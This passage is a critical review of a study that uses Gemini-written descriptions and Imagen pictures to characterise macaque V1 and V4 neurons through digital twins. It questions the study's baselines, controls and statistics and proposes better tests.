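| | Above 99th | 438 | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, suppressing | Below 10th | 343 | 59.5% | 43.8% |
| | Below 5th | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |
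| | Below 1st | 343 | 47.8% | 4.0% |

The descriptions of V1 neurons mostly mention the orientation of edges, the width of stripes, and whether the feature is lighter or darker than its background. The V4 descriptions combine shape, colour and texture. Both match what neuroscientists knew about these areas, and Lad and colleagues say the descriptions reveal no new kind of selectivity. They treat V1 as a positive control because the pipeline found the textbook properties without any instruction in neuroscience.

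The control is weaker than it seems because the prompt asks for the feature's orientation and its "contrast or polarity" with the background. Those terms were therefore likely to appear whatever the captions contained. A stricter control would compare each description with the orientation and stripe width that most strongly activate the neuron's twin. Researchers can measure both by showing the twin a series of striped patches.

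### Suppression in V1

The score for suppression is low in V1 because many of the suppressing descriptions fail completely, while the rest work about as well as they do in V4. Of the 343 non-sparse V1 neurons, 139 missed even the easiest threshold, the bottom 10 per cent. Of the 204 that reached it, 164 (80 per cent) also reached the bottom 1 per cent, nearly the same share as in V4 (131 of 165).

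Lad and colleagues offer several possible reasons and say that their experiments can't distinguish between them. One is that many different stimuli may suppress the same V1 cell, so a single description covers only some of them. But a description can pass this test by naming just one effective stimulus. The dual-feature study also found that the least activating images of non-sparse V1 neurons resembled one another about as much as the most activating ones did, so a description of what those images share should have been enough, provided the words and the generated pictures preserved those shared features.

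Another possible reason is that words, or the image generator, are too imprecise to capture exact orientations and stripe widths. Lad and colleagues add that an imprecise picture may still suppress a V1 cell, because a broad range of stimuli does so, but would miss the narrower range that excites it. That argument predicts that suppression should be easier to describe than excitation, but they found the opposite.

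The spatial search probably explains why imprecision harms the exciting descriptions so little. Almost any picture with stripes of about the right width will excite a V1 cell at some angle. Suppression may depend on details that rotation cannot add, such as a particular texture. The prompt may also contribute, since Lad and colleagues developed it on V4 neurons only.

To narrow this down, Imagen could redraw each least activating photograph from its own caption, and the twin could predict the neuron's response. If the redrawn photographs lowered the predicted response, the problem would lie in condensing 15 captions into one paragraph. Otherwise, it would lie in the captions or the generator. Lad and colleagues redrew photographs from their captions but compared the results only by DINOv3 similarity.

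### Similar neurons and similar descriptions

Lad and colleagues asked whether neurons with similar selectivity receive similar descriptions, because a description could drive its neuron and still contain little information about how that neuron differs from others. They used representational similarity analysis, which Doerig and colleagues applied to photographs and human brain responses, but compared pairs of neurons instead of pairs of photographs.

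Each neuron gets a vector $v_i$, such as the average embedding of the captions of its top images. The similarity of neurons $i$ and $j$ is the correlation between their vectors:

$$S_{ij} = \mathrm{corr}(v_i, v_j)$$

A second kind of vector, such as the average response of the whole population of twins to the same images, gives a second set of similarities $S'_{ij}$. The alignment of the two kinds of vector is the correlation between $S_{ij}$ and $S'_{ij}$ over all pairs of neurons (20,910 pairs in V4). This table shows how closely other representations align with the twins' responses to the top images.

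| Representation | V4 | V1 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 embeddings of the top images | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Text embeddings of their captions | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Text embeddings of the descriptions | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| DINOv3 embeddings of the generated images | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| The twins' responses to the generated images | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The last row covers the full loop, from a neuron's top images to words, then to new pictures and back to the twins. The project page by Lad and colleagues gives 0.52 for V4 instead of 0.49. When they shuffled the neurons' labels, the correlations almost always stayed below 0.04, so all the values in the table are far above chance. This is the study's best evidence that the descriptions capture differences between neurons.

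Part of the alignment may come from neurons that share top images. A photograph that is among the top images of two neurons makes them look similar in the first two rows of the table, whatever the captions contain. Lad and colleagues set aside 7 of each neuron's 15 top images and used them to decide the neurons' order in the matrices. This does not reduce the effect of shared images, because the order does not affect the correlations. They could have used one set of images for the twins' responses and the other for the captions.

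In V1, most of the information loss seems to happen when Gemini condenses the captions into descriptions. The table shows alignment falling from 0.51 for the captions to 0.23 for the descriptions, before Imagen has drawn anything. In V4, the same step does not lower the alignment. Lad and colleagues suggest a different reason why the full loop does worse in V1, which is that text-to-image models draw stripes and edges poorly. The table's figures cover only exciting images, but the suppressing descriptions come from the same kind of step and may lose information too.

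In both areas, the pictures made from the descriptions align better with the twins than the descriptions do. Lad and colleagues interpret this as the generator recovering information the text lost, but a picture made from a description can't contain more information about the neuron than the description did. More likely, the small language model's embeddings of the descriptions left out some of their content.

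None of this shows that the monkey's visual cortex organises the world as language does. In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Prince, Alvarez and colleagues used language models to predict how the visual cortex of humans and macaques responds to 1,000 captioned photographs, and the predictions were accurate for both species. Macaques have no language, so an animal doesn't need language for its visual responses to match such predictions.

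### Is the random baseline fair?

The headline comparison in V4 is 96.1 per cent for the descriptions and 8.8 per cent for random photographs. According to the caption of the results table, the first figure is the share of neurons whose best generated image passed the threshold. Each description has 15 images, so a fair baseline would take the best of 15 random photographs. A random photograph exceeds the 95th percentile 5 per cent of the time by definition, so at least one of 15 does so with probability

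$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 0.54$$

The search over angles and positions can only raise this, but the reported figure is 8.8 per cent. Likewise, the best of 15 random photographs should exceed the 99th percentile for 14 per cent of neurons, but the table lists none in V4. The random column therefore can't show the best of 15 photographs.

The values in that column look more like medians. If the program adjusts each of 15 random photographs to suit the neuron and then takes the median result, many neurons should be near the 90th percentile and almost none above the 99th. One of the figures reports median percentiles. So either both columns are medians and the table's caption is wrong, or the table compares the best generated image with a typical random one.

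If both are medians, the comparison is fair and the result is better than the caption implies, since a typical generated picture would then beat 95 per cent of photographs. If the descriptions got the best of 15 and the random photographs did not, the baseline is much too low. Suppose the search is worth about five independent tries per photograph. This would put the median random photograph at about the 87th percentile, which roughly fits the reported figures. The best of 15 would then be the best of 75 tries, and would exceed the 95th percentile for

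$$1 - 0.95^{75} \approx 98\%$$

of neurons. On that reading, the 96.1 per cent would be no better than chance. The result for the 99th percentile would survive, since the same calculation gives 53 per cent for random photographs and the descriptions reached 84.4 per cent in V4. The calculation is rough, because different rotations of one photograph are not really independent tries.

The V1 suppression results favour the fairer reading, that the figure is a median. The best of 15 random photographs should fall below the 10th percentile for at least 79 per cent of neurons, but the images generated from Gemini's descriptions did so for only 59.5 per cent. If that figure already takes the best of 15 images, the descriptions did worse than choosing photographs at random. Many of the descriptions could have been misleading, but a median is the simpler explanation. Lad and colleagues also write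 in their methods of "best-augmented generated images", which could mean that each image was in its best position, without any choice among the 15. The word "best" in the table's caption may mean the same thing.

The code would settle the question, but the project page lists it as "coming soon". The page repeats the V4 results but doesn't explain the random column further, and neither does the appendix.

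The V1 figure of 8.1 per cent is also impossible for 438 neurons, because 35 of 438 is 8.0 per cent and 36 is 8.2. It fits the 443 neurons in the dual-feature study, so the two V1 columns probably cover slightly different sets of neurons, which suggests that they come from separate analyses. The difference of five neurons has no practical effect on the comparison.

### Descriptions of other neurons as a baseline

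Even a corrected version of this baseline would be easy to beat, because random photographs differ from the generated pictures in many ways besides the description. The generated pictures tend to show one prominent feature, clearly lit and at a suitable size. They may also have stronger contrast, since Lad and colleagues describe matching contrast for the 1.2 million photographs but not for the generated pictures. Any of these differences could raise a V4 twin's response regardless of the description.

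A better baseline would use pictures made from other neurons' descriptions, with the same style, generator and number of tries, so that only the match between description and neuron would differ. Kopf and colleagues ran this control for PRISM, and Willeke and colleagues ran a similar one in living animals by showing V4 cells the images designed for other cells.

The gap is likely to be much smaller with this baseline. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that the features that strongly excite or suppress one neuron often do the same to others in the same area. An eye-like picture may therefore drive many V4 neurons above the 95th percentile. LaVCa had the same problem in one place-selective area, where descriptions borrowed from other voxels achieved most of the original score.

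If borrowed descriptions drove 60 per cent of V4 neurons above the 95th percentile, for example, the 96.1 per cent would mostly show that the pipeline had identified what V4 neurons respond to in general. The similarity analysis suggests that the descriptions are more specific than that, but it doesn't show how much of each neuron's score depends on that specificity.

### Descriptions that are too narrow or too broad

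As with the CoSy benchmark, pictures made from a description can't reveal what the description leaves out. If the eye neuron responded to any dark round spot on a lighter background, "a glossy, eye-like form" would still pass this test, although it omits buttons, berries and holes. Gemini is also prompted to describe what can vary, which should help. But the pictures generated for this neuron showed too narrow a range of backgrounds, even though they were meant to include such variation.

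A description can also be too broad and still pass if only the best of 15 pictures counts towards the score. "Animal faces", for example, would probably produce at least one picture with a clear eye in the right place. Using the median score would catch more of these cases, because most of the pictures would have to score well.

The threshold is also far below the responses that define the neuron's preference. The top 5 per cent of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000 images, but Gemini wrote the description from only 15. The difference in firing rate could be large for a sparse neuron. Suppose such a neuron fires 40 times a second for its top images, 4 times for a photograph at the 95th percentile, and 2 times for most others. A picture that makes it fire 5 times a second would pass, although that is an eighth of its response to the top images.

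Lad and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the extreme range is a weaker result than matching the original images, and they call a direct comparison of the responses a natural next step. Researchers could easily do this with the twins. For each neuron, they would subtract the baseline from the response to the generated pictures and from the response to the top 15 ImageNet photographs, then divide the first by the second. The ratio would distinguish a picture that barely reaches the extreme range from one that drives the neuron as strongly as those photographs do.

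One way to find descriptions that are too narrow would be to have a vision-language model rate how well each of several thousand new photographs fits the description, then correlate the ratings with the twin's responses. LINE's labels for artificial neurons looked excellent on generated images but predicted very little of the response to ordinary photographs. The V4 descriptions are much more detailed and may well do better, but we can't determine by how much from the percentile scores.

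### From the twins to the recorded neurons

Lad and colleagues described only neurons that passed the dual-feature study's threshold for an accurate twin. In V4, 205 of the 394 recorded neurons (52 per cent) met that threshold. Of these, 197 (96.1 per cent) passed the test for excitation, which is half of the neurons recorded. The other half have either no description or one that failed the test. The excluded neurons may also be harder to describe, because a captioner trained on similar images may be poor at describing features that ResNet-50 lacks.

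The selection matters much less in V1. In the revised version of the dual-feature paper, Karantzas and colleagues report that 443 of 453 V1 neurons (98 per cent) passed the same threshold. The 438 in the language study would be 97 per cent of that total. Lad and colleagues write that they kept 84 per cent, but this seems to be an error carried over from the first version of the dual-feature paper.

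Lad and colleagues also caution that all their tools learned from similar images. The photographs come from ImageNet, the V4 twins use a network trained on ImageNet, and the training data of Gemini and Imagen overlap heavily with it. A feature that is common in such photographs is easy for the twin to represent, for Gemini to name and for Imagen to draw. The three could therefore agree on a feature that has little effect on the neuron.

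Lad and colleagues reply that random ImageNet photographs do far worse when passed through the same twin, so shared training can't explain the whole result. If the baseline is sound, this shows that the descriptions contain information about the twins. It doesn't rule out that a twin differs from its neuron in ways that suit Gemini and Imagen. They accept that the results may not hold beyond ImageNet-like images, and recommend trying scientific images, artworks and twins built on networks with different training data.

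Karantzas and colleagues have already trained one such twin, their second V4 model, which has no pretrained core. Running the generated pictures through it would show how much of the 96.1 per cent depends on ResNet-50 and would need no new recordings.

The most important limitation is that no monkey saw the generated pictures. Lad and colleagues reply that they kept only well-predicted neurons and that Willeke and colleagues have checked similar twins in the living animal. That check used only exciting images and especially well-predicted cells, so it gives good support for descriptions of what excites such cells but less for descriptions of what suppresses them, and suppression is the most original part of the study. The story experiment on human voxels gives reason for caution, because descriptions that passed on the encoding model had a much smaller effect in the brain, and sometimes none.

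Existing recordings could provide part of the missing test. A vision-language model could rate how well each test image shown to the monkeys fits a neuron's description, and the ratings could be compared with the recorded responses, much as Matsuyama and colleagues did for voxels. This would use real spikes and images that the twins were not trained on. However, the 150 test images for V4 may include very few eyes, so the test would work best for non-sparse neurons, which respond in a graded way to most photographs.

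Lad and colleagues call direct tests in the animal an "essential next step". To test one neuron's description, an experimenter could show the animal 15 pictures made from that description, 15 made from another neuron's description, and the neuron's 15 top photographs. At the pace of the original recordings, showing all 45 images 20 times each would take 60 trials, or about two minutes of steady gaze.
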